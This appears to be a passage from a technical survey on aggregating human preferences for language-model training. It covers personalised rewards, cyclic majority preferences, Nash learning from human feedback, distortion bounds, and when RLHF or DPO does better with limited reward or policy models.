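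Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids sorting annotators into groups. It fits a small set of rewards whose combined choices reproduce the observed split on each pair. But quite different sets of rewards can reproduce the same splits, as the two populations with even splits show, so the individual rewards may not correspond to any real group. In either design, someone still has to decide how to use the rewards. A system could show several answers, pick a reward at random for each conversation, or use the reward that best matches the user.

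Personalised models learn a reward for each user. Fitting each reward from scratch would take too much data, so the models typically represent a user by a few numbers, such as weights on reward components that all users share, and estimate these from a handful of choices. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a model trained on the pooled data will be direct with everyone. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation, models that adapt to the user outperform those that do not by 15–30%.

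Gârbacea answers six objections. One is that current models already satisfy most people. Gârbacea replies that overall satisfaction can hide the users whose preferences differ from the majority's. Another is that personal models would cost too much and need too much data. Gârbacea replies that one existing system serves thousands of small add-on modules from a single graphics processor, and that a few examples per user already help. A third is that improving general capabilities should come first. Gârbacea replies that an explanation at the wrong level fails the user however capable the model is. These replies are convincing for matters such as tone and level of detail.

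Gârbacea's reply to the objection that preferences are unstable is less convincing. It is that instability calls for better models of preferences, not less personalisation. But some people in Ghafouri and colleagues' data gave very different ratings to an identical exchange, and a personal model has few other labels to average out such noise. A fifth objection is that a detailed profile of someone's values and weaknesses would make manipulation easier. Gârbacea answers that pooled models also manipulate people, by making them more alike. Even if that is true, a model without a profile cannot tailor its persuasion as precisely to one person's weaknesses. Gârbacea does take this risk seriously, along with filter bubbles and loss of privacy, and proposes independent audits and a right for users to inspect and delete what a system has learned about them.

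The last objection is that personalisation would undermine shared standards. Gârbacea responds by limiting what a system may adapt. The system can freely adjust style, format and level of expertise, but it needs safeguards, such as transparency and user control, on sensitive or value-laden topics. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and rules against harming others stay the same for everyone.

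Under these limits, personalisation would help the low-income students if they disclose their income or the system infers it. It would not settle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since someone who asks for harmful help would prefer to get it. The rules against harm have to be the same for people who disagree about what is harmful, so developers still need a way to combine their judgements.

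## Group preferences that run in cycles, and training without a single reward

Majority voting is an obvious way to combine judgements, but majority preferences can run in a circle even when each person's own preferences are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
- Annotator 3: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

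The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, because they have the same Borda count. RLHF and DPO then leave the policy unchanged on this prompt. If the three rankings have 34%, 33% and 33% support in a larger population, A gets a slightly higher reward than the others. A policy that maximises this reward without a KL penalty always answers A, although 66% of people prefer C to A.

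### When a reward can represent a group

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) count a reward as representing a group if it scores the majority's choice higher in every pair of responses. They prove that, when no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order represent the group. Any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough to detect a cycle.

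To see how common cycles are, Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these divisions produced a cycle. They also prove that with $n$ responses and at least three annotators who each pick a ranking uniformly at random, a cycle occurs with probability at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2n}$, for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

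The probability rises quickly because more responses contain more triples that could form a cycle. Three annotators can rank three responses in $6^3 = 216$ ways, and 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 150 responses, it is at least 94%.

Uniformly random rankings are unrealistic, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish. The theorem also holds if some responses are more popular than others, as long as the annotators choose independently and the popularity weights stay within fixed limits as responses are added. But even when a cycle almost certainly exists somewhere, most triples may be free of cycles, as 17 out of 18 are with three annotators. Knowing how badly a reward fits is therefore more useful than knowing whether a perfect one exists.

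### The zero-sum test

If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, the log-odds are $f(A,B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the difference in reward, $r(A) - r(B)$. Going around three responses, the rewards cancel:

$$f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0$$

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triple, we can pick any response $C$ as the zero point, set $r(A) = f(A,C)$ for every response $A$, and recover all the log-odds exactly. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this test to measure how far preferences are from any Bradley-Terry reward. In the three-annotator example, each of the log-odds is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the sum is about 2.08.

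The sum of the log-odds can be just as large when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. In an earlier example, 60% of people preferred A to B, 90% preferred B to C and 60% preferred A to C. These majorities fit the order A, B, C, so a reward can represent them in Liu and colleagues' sense. But the log-odds sum to $0.41 + 2.20 - 0.41 = 2.20$, slightly more than in the cycle.

Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over randomly drawn triples and call the result the triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$. They relate it to DPO's excess loss, which is how much higher the training loss is than that of a predictor that knows the true split on every pair. If the scores are flexible enough, the lowest achievable excess loss satisfies

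$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I} \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}$$

The lower bound requires the true and predicted shares to stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In the three-annotator example, with responses drawn uniformly at random, $\mathcal{I}$ is about 0.96, which gives a lower bound of 0.018 and an upper bound of 0.040. The actual excess loss is 0.038. A larger network can remove the error from inflexible scores, but the error from cyclic preferences remains.

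Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which gives no direct estimate of how people split on each pair.

### Representations that hide disagreement

A reward model doesn't score raw text. It converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from that. Two responses with the same embedding get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

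- The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same.
- The agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding preserves but no single reward can fit.

Suppose the embedding in the three-annotator example does not distinguish A from C. B loses to A two thirds of the time and beats C two thirds of the time, so it appears to split evenly with the merged response. Giving every response the same reward fits these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and all of the 0.038 excess loss is embedding loss. An embedding that separates all three responses has no embedding loss, but it reveals the cycle, so the same 0.038 becomes agreement cost.

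Dong and colleagues conclude that richer embeddings reduce embedding loss but can increase agreement cost, the other part of the total loss. They measured both on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). As the number of embedding dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Only MT-Bench concerns AI responses. Agreement cost includes every departure from Bradley-Terry, not only cycles.

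If a larger embedding contains all the information in a smaller one, the best achievable total cannot rise, because the reward model can ignore the additional features. The lowest total occurring at an intermediate size is therefore not a reason to prefer a smaller embedding. The total presumably increased because the rewards were not the best fit for their embedding. In the DPO tests, for example, the policy stayed fixed as the embedding changed. The split still helps diagnose a reward model that has stopped improving, because better features can reduce only the embedding loss.

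### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes training without a reward for each response. The method first trains a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can start as a language model prompted to compare answers, and then learn from human comparisons. It can represent cycles because it does not have to derive its predictions from a separate score for each response. If it is flexible enough, it also depends much less than a reward model on which pairs people compared.

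The second step sets up a game between two policies. Each answers the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. Training looks for the policy with the best worst-case result:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The game is the same for both players, so some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning that if both players use it, neither gains by switching.

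For the three-annotator example, let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities that the policy gives each answer. Against an opponent that always answers A, the policy gains when it answers C and loses equally when it answers B, so it needs $p_C \ge p_B$ to avoid losing on average. Against B it needs $p_A \ge p_C$, and against C it needs $p_B \ge p_A$. All three hold only if each probability is one third. With the 34%, 33% and 33% split, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C, whereas the reward-maximising policy jumps to always answering A. Munos and colleagues cite this smoothness as an advantage of their method.

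A language model has too many possible responses to solve the game directly. Instead, the current policy and an opponent each answer every prompt, and the preference model compares their answers. Its output is the reward for reinforcement learning. In the main version, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one. With the same kind of KL penalty as in RLHF, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD converges to it when the policy can set the probability of each response separately.

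*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF-trained model in a test on summarising text. The judge was another language model, PaLM 2. Nash learning trains models to maximise win rate, so this test favours it. The test does not measure whether people get more of what they value.

### How much value training can lose

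Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this question with a measure called distortion. Each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own, in which the reward difference is $\beta$ times the difference in utility. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the training method achieves, in the worst case over populations. When a KL constraint limits how far the policy may move from the reference policy, the best achievable utility is also subject to that limit. With unlimited comparisons, the bounds are:

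| Method | No KL constraint | KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

The exact bound on distortion for Nash learning is $\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$. If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34, so the policy achieves at least 43% of the best average utility. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint is the square of the Nash learning bound, or about 5.5 in this example.

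No method can guarantee less than 2.34 here if each person gives only one comparison. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. With $\beta = 4.6$, every pair splits evenly, so the comparisons do not reveal which response is special, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other. The learner has to guess, and with many responses it will almost always miss the special one.

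The loss arises because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. When $\beta = 4.6$, a difference in utility of $d$ raises the probability of choosing the better response above one half by at least $0.49d$ and at most $1.15d$. A weak preference can therefore count 2.34 times as much per unit of utility as a strong one. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, so

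$$0 \;\le\; 1.15\,U_{\text{Nash}} - 0.49\,U_{\text{best}}$$

which gives the ratio of 2.34. RLHF offers no such direct comparison. It scores each response against the pool of responses in the data, and the factor of 2.34 can enter twice.

### Why a KL constraint hurts RLHF

The pool matters even more when the policy has to stay near the reference policy. A small version of Gölz and colleagues' construction has three possible answers and $\beta = 4.6$:

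| Answer | Value to 4% of people | Value to the other 96% | Average value | Wins against the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | – |
| Short answer | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Joke | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

Suppose nearly all comparisons in the data include the full answer. The joke does slightly better against it than the short answer does, so the joke gets a higher fitted reward than the short answer. This does harm when the policy can't switch to the full answer, which has the highest reward. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives either the short answer or the joke, with equal probability, and the KL constraint lets the trained policy choose freely between those two but prevents it from giving the full answer much more often. RLHF then picks the joke, which has about a fifth of the short answer's average value. When $\beta = 10$, the same construction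 can make the short answer's average value about 640 times the joke's, compared with Nash learning's bound of 5.

Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the two available answers directly, and 70% of people prefer the short answer to the joke. Its distortion bound holds no matter how the dataset's pairs were chosen, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. RLHF's distortion is unbounded, even for a fixed $\beta$, if the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other.

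These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. Developers often collect comparisons of the model's own responses, which makes this mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy. With a KL penalty, Nash learning's guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that are no further from the reference policy than it is, as Halpern and colleagues also explain. If a strong penalty keeps the policy almost unchanged, it can therefore meet the guarantee without being very useful.

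### Objections to Nash learning

Nash learning takes more computation than RLHF because it has to solve a max-min problem instead of maximising a fixed reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* identifies this as the method's drawback. The extra computation brings little benefit if preferences nearly fit the Bradley-Terry model, since without a KL penalty both methods then choose the same response.

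The policy may also have to randomise. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if some response beats every other by a majority. In their model of random rankings, the chance that such a response exists falls towards zero as the number of responses $n$ grows, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three annotators. They welcome the resulting mixtures of responses as a way to preserve minority preferences.

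But the mixture does not have to match the support for each response. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. A and C are each the first choice of 40%, yet the equilibrium policy gives C 60% of the time and A only 20%. Each response's weight depends on the size of the majority between the other two, and C gets the most because the largest majority is the 80% who prefer A to B. Randomising is also a poor way to decide whether to help with something dangerous, since a user who is refused can ask again until the answer changes. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead proposes a sequential game in which one policy commits to a response and the other chooses its own after seeing it.

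A more basic objection is that average utility may be the wrong standard. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends average utility with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Under this theorem, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, society treats everyone symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Someone who gives safety strict priority rejects one of those axioms, continuity. The sum also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and it leaves out people whom a response harms but who took no part in the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility necessary but not sufficient.

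A policy can also do well on average and still serve a particular group badly. In the college-admissions example, a majority prefers campus visits to each of the other two responses, so Nash learning would recommend visits to low-income students just as RLHF does. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a policy that can answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. It achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per person. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

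Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are close to the ideal of 1, which suggests that ordinary disagreements can be much milder than the worst case. Designers must name the groups in advance, and the system must know which ones each user belongs to.

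All these guarantees assume accurate knowledge of how people split on each pair of responses. The preference model has to predict this split for responses nobody has compared, and training can drift towards responses on which its predictions are wrong. A preference model that starts as a language model may also inherit that model's inconsistencies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that repeated comparisons by a language model can form cycles, and that pooling several orderings, each consistent on its own, can explain them. A cycle in the preference model's predictions may therefore come from the original language model rather than from disagreement among people. The distortion bounds also treat each prompt separately and assume that the policy can assign any probability to any response, which a network of limited size cannot always do.

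## When the reward model or the language model is too small: RLHF against DPO

A network can be too small for its task even when the training signal is sound. To isolate this problem, suppose that all annotators share one true reward $r^*$, that they choose between responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. These assumptions rule out preferences that no reward fits. If the reward model and the language model are both flexible enough, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. If either model is too small, the resulting policies can differ, and the better method depends on which model is too small.

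### DPO as a projection

DPO starts from RLHF's best policy $\pi^*$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term, in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. DPO drops it and assigns every policy $\pi$ an implicit reward, $\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Training then adjusts the policy until differences in implicit reward predict people's choices as well as possible.

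This derivation assumes that the policy can set each response's probability separately. A real language model cannot, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible pairs of prompt and response. It can therefore express only some implicit rewards, and the true reward is usually not among them. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then selects

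$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards the policy class can express, $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times people compared $y$ with $y'$, and $p^*$ and $p_r$ are the true and predicted probabilities that $y$ wins. DPO projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$, giving the most weight to the pairs compared most often. Pukdee and colleagues found the same weighting for reward models, but in DPO the candidate rewards depend on what the language model can express.

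If the true reward lies in $\mathcal{R}$, it predicts every pair perfectly and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the counts determine which pairs DPO gets wrong.

### Three responses and one adjustable number

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $t$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $(e^t, e^{-t}, 1)$. At $t = 0$, where training starts, each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. Raising $t$ moves probability from the best response to the second best, so a good training method should lower $t$.

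Relative to response 3, the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2 are $\beta t$ and $-\beta t$, while their true rewards are 1 and 2. No value of $t$ matches both, because the first requires a positive $t$ and the second a negative $t$.

Let $\beta = 1$. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO mainly has to reproduce the fact that response 1 wins 73% of them. It does this by raising $t$ towards 1, which also makes the best response less likely. At $t = 0.5$, the expected reward is already down to about 1.88. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, DPO lowers $t$ to −0.5 and the expected reward rises to about 2.20. Gopalan and colleagues ran DPO on two less extreme mixtures:

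| Comparisons of 1 and 2 | Comparisons of 2 and 3 | Comparisons of 1 and 3 | Learned $t$ | Chance of best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.40 | 21% | 1.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |

With the uneven mixture, DPO makes the policy worse than before training, even though the preferences are accurate. Poor coverage does not cause this, because the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

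RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids this. Whatever the proportions of the comparisons, it would choose the $t$ that maximises true reward minus the KL penalty. That $t$ is close to −1 and gives an expected reward of 2.42.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modification of DPO that keeps its single training stage but is designed to find the policy that RLHF would find. It relies on the fact that some changes to a reward do not affect what RLHF does with a limited policy. In the example, a small increase in $t$ from zero raises the probability of response 1 as much as it lowers that of response 2, and leaves response 3 unchanged. Adding the same bonus to the rewards for responses 1 and 2 therefore does not cause RLHF to move $t$ in either direction.

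AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each response and fits these variables together with the policy. It allows only values that leave RLHF's first step away from the reference policy unchanged. For a single prompt, the condition is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = 0$$

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. In the example, this means $\delta(1) = \delta(2)$. With $t = -0.5$ and a bonus of 1.5 for both responses, the totals relative to response 3 are 1 and 2, exactly as they should be. Every pair now fits, so the counts no longer matter. In the tests, AuxDPO found $t = -0.5$ with both mixtures. Without the condition, the auxiliary variables could account for all the preferences by themselves and leave the policy untrained.

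AuxDPO approximates RLHF near the reference policy, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that the two agree closely when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy there. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO moves only about halfway to RLHF's optimum of −1.

For a real language model, AuxDPO uses two auxiliary variables per comparison and enforces the condition approximately with a penalty on each batch. This takes more memory than DPO. In a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, most of the GPUs used about 82 GiB each, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

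Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which consists of exam questions, and RewardBench 2, which consists of better and worse responses to prompts. They trained some models on part of the same benchmark and others on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the untrained model, where accuracy means scoring the better response above the worse one:

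| Model | Benchmark | DPO, same benchmark | AuxDPO, same benchmark | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
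| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, although IPO, an older variant of DPO, beat both in one. The models' own answers improved too. Llama 3.1-8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO on the same data.

In an experiment that bears more directly on the size of the policy class, the researchers trained different fractions of each model, from the last quarter of its layers to the whole network. They also tried training only the last layer or a small add-on to it. They report that AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained the fewest parameters, as the theory predicts. But none of the language-model tests includes RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy that RLHF would have found. AuxDPO's variables can adjust the score of individual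 responses, so they might also help in other ways, for example by compensating for mistaken labels.

### RLHF and DPO in four cases

The three-response example limits only the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) also considers reward models that are too small. It evaluates a policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty, the objective that both RLHF and DPO are meant to maximise.

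One of their constructions covers all four combinations. There are again three responses, but now two are equally good, with rewards of 1, and the third has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. A limited policy has the form $(e^t, e^{-t}, 1)$, as before. A limited reward model has to score response 3 at the average of the other two. With $\beta = 0.1$, the values are as follows, where an untrained policy scores 0.67:

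| | Flexible policy | Limited policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible reward model** | RLHF 0.96, DPO 0.96 | RLHF 0.89, DPO 0.67 |
| **Limited reward model** | RLHF 0.67, DPO 0.96 | RLHF 0.67, DPO 0.67 |

When both are flexible, both methods find the optimal policy, which splits its probability between the two good responses.

RLHF does better than DPO when only the policy is limited. The policy can make the bad response unlikely only by heavily favouring one good response over the other. RLHF still moves the policy in that direction, because either good response earns full reward. DPO instead fits the policy to people's choices in every pair, and people split evenly between the two good responses. Moving $t$ away from 0 in either direction would better fit one good response's wins over the bad one, but it would worsen the fit to the other's wins and to the even split. DPO therefore stays at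 $t = 0$ and gives the bad response a third of the probability.

When only the reward model is limited, DPO does better than RLHF. The limited reward model fits the comparisons best by giving all three responses the same score, and these scores give RLHF no basis for changing the policy. DPO does not use a separate reward model and finds the optimum.

If both the reward model and the language model are limited, the result depends on how their limits compare. In the table, the limits are equivalent because the limited policy's implicit rewards also put response 3 midway between the others. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy in such cases, since both fit the same set of rewards to the same data. If one class is larger than the other, either method can do better. A larger reward class can even make RLHF worse, although the values differ by less than 0.00001 in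 the example that shows this.

The equivalent case also qualifies Gopalan and colleagues' statement that RLHF can never lower the average reward. A policy that maximises true reward minus the KL penalty must score at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]$$

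The expected reward therefore cannot fall. But this assumes that the reward model has learned $r^*$ accurately, a condition Gopalan and colleagues state. If the reward model is too small, the inequality holds only for the learned reward. In the example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, suppose the reward model also has to score response 3 at the average of the other two. With the uneven mixture of comparisons, it learns scores of 0.4, −0.4 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, RLHF sets $t = 0.4$, and the expected reward falls to 1.90, as it does with DPO, even if the policy is fully flexible.

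The two papers are therefore compatible. Gopalan and colleagues analyse a limited policy with an accurate reward model, the case that favours RLHF. They show that DPO can make the policy worse in this case, whereas in Shi and colleagues' symmetrical example it only fails to improve the policy.

### How the loss depends on the reward error

Shi and colleagues also bound the loss. If $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward after training, then DPO's policy falls short of the fully flexible optimum by at most

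$$\max_{y,y'} \Big|\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big) - \big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\Big|$$

The same bound holds for RLHF, with the learned reward as $\hat r$, if the policy class can express the best policy for that reward. If it cannot, the bound has a second term for the policy's error.

The bound refers to the reward that training selects, and the class may contain a better one, so performance may degrade less gracefully than it appears to. With rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the best available implicit reward has a largest error of 1.5, but the one DPO selects under the uneven mixture has a largest error of 2.4. Rarely compared pairs can make this gap much larger. Suppose some candidate predicts every reward difference to within a small $\varepsilon$. If the reward differences are moderate, the fit only guarantees an error of at most about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{w}$ on a pair that makes up a share $w$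 of the data. For a pair with a 1% share, that is ten times $\varepsilon$.

### When new comparisons help DPO

Online DPO collects new comparisons between responses from the current policy during training. This changes the weights in the projection, so it can change the policy DPO learns.

Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, which draws new pairs from the policy during training, can help when the reward model and the policy have equivalent limits. In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the limited policy can vary a parameter $t$ only between −2 and 2. People nearly always prefer response 1 to the others and response 2 to response 3. Raising $t$ fits the preferences for response 1 better but the preference for response 2 over response 3 worse. With equal numbers of each comparison, ordinary DPO settles at $t \approx 0.76$, where the policy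 gives response 1 59% of the time. Only 13% of new pairs drawn from this policy would compare responses 2 and 3, down from a third. Online DPO therefore gives less weight to these conflicting pairs and reaches $t = 2$, where the policy gives response 1 87% of the time and the expected reward is 21.0, up from about 15.8.

RLHF gets the same result as ordinary DPO here, because its reward model learns only from the original pairs. Refitting the reward model to the new comparisons should help RLHF too, so this advantage comes from the data as much as from DPO.

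Online DPO does not reliably help when only the policy is too small. Shi and colleagues tried PILAF, a method of choosing pairs designed to bring online DPO closer to RLHF's objective. It favours pairs with large gaps in implicit reward, to compensate for the flat ends of the logistic curve. But when two responses have equal rewards and the third is worse, online DPO with PILAF still returns to $t = 0$, where ordinary DPO ends up, because people still split evenly between the two good responses in the new data.

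When both model classes are flexible, ordinary DPO already finds the optimal policy, so online DPO need not improve on it. Online DPO with PILAF approximates the path RLHF takes to that optimum, but the approximation gets worse as the rewards get larger or the current fit gets poorer.

### Why the policy has a harder target

Developers have often used reward models much smaller than the policies they train. Shi and colleagues cite a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI trained in 2022 with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They argue that this can work because a reward model has a simpler function to learn.

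A reward model scores a finished response. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to choose each token according to what is likely to follow. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $\exp(q^*/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. For the final token, $q^*$ is the reward of the finished response. For any earlier token $y_t$, it depends on the next token $s$:

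$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(q^*(s)/\beta)\big]$$

The expectation is over the tokens the reference policy might generate next, and $q^*$ also depends on the text so far. Because this holds at every step, the value of the first token depends on every continuation the reference policy might generate.

Suppose a correct solution to a maths problem earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. The first token determines which of two methods the model uses. The reference policy completes one method correctly 1% of the time and the other 50% of the time. The values of $q^*$ for these two tokens are about 0.54 and 0.93, so the optimal policy's odds of starting with the more reliable method are about 50 times the reference policy's. To get these odds right, the policy must predict how often the reference policy would succeed with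 each method, whereas a reward model only has to recognise a correct solution.

This also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only $k$ of $d$ features matter to the reward for the first token. The optimal policy's $q^*$ can still depend on all $d$ features, because it also reflects what the reference policy would generate next. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in reward differences is of order $k\log d/n$ for reward learning and $d/n$ for DPO. For $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, reward learning needs about one fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

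The faster rate requires a search for the few relevant features, which can take a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues prove only a bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for an efficient alternative. With a million comparisons, this bound is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The efficient method may do better than its bound, but these results do not show that it beats DPO on large datasets.

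### Judging responses without being able to write them

Some researchers similarly argue that DPO's implicit rewards rank responses less accurately than ordinary reward models because a DPO model has to write good responses as well as recognise them, and writing them is often harder. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, even though the model could not produce a single correct route.

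This is possible because implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy scores correct responses one unit above incorrect ones if training multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the reference policy answered correctly once in a billion attempts, the trained policy would still succeed only about once in 45,000.

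Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference in accuracy to how much each kind of reward model relies on wording. An ordinary reward model works from an embedding of the whole response, so two responses with similar meanings tend to get similar scores. An implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens, so raising it for one response may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards did worse than ordinary reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but about as well or better when the test moved from general chat to maths and code.

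These findings show that the size of the model class is not the only reason a DPO model can rank responses poorly. Two reward models trained from the same language model on the same data can generalise differently because they compute their scores differently. The findings do not refute Shi and colleagues' argument about tokens, because a policy that ranks responses well may still write them poorly.

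### Experiments with GPT-2

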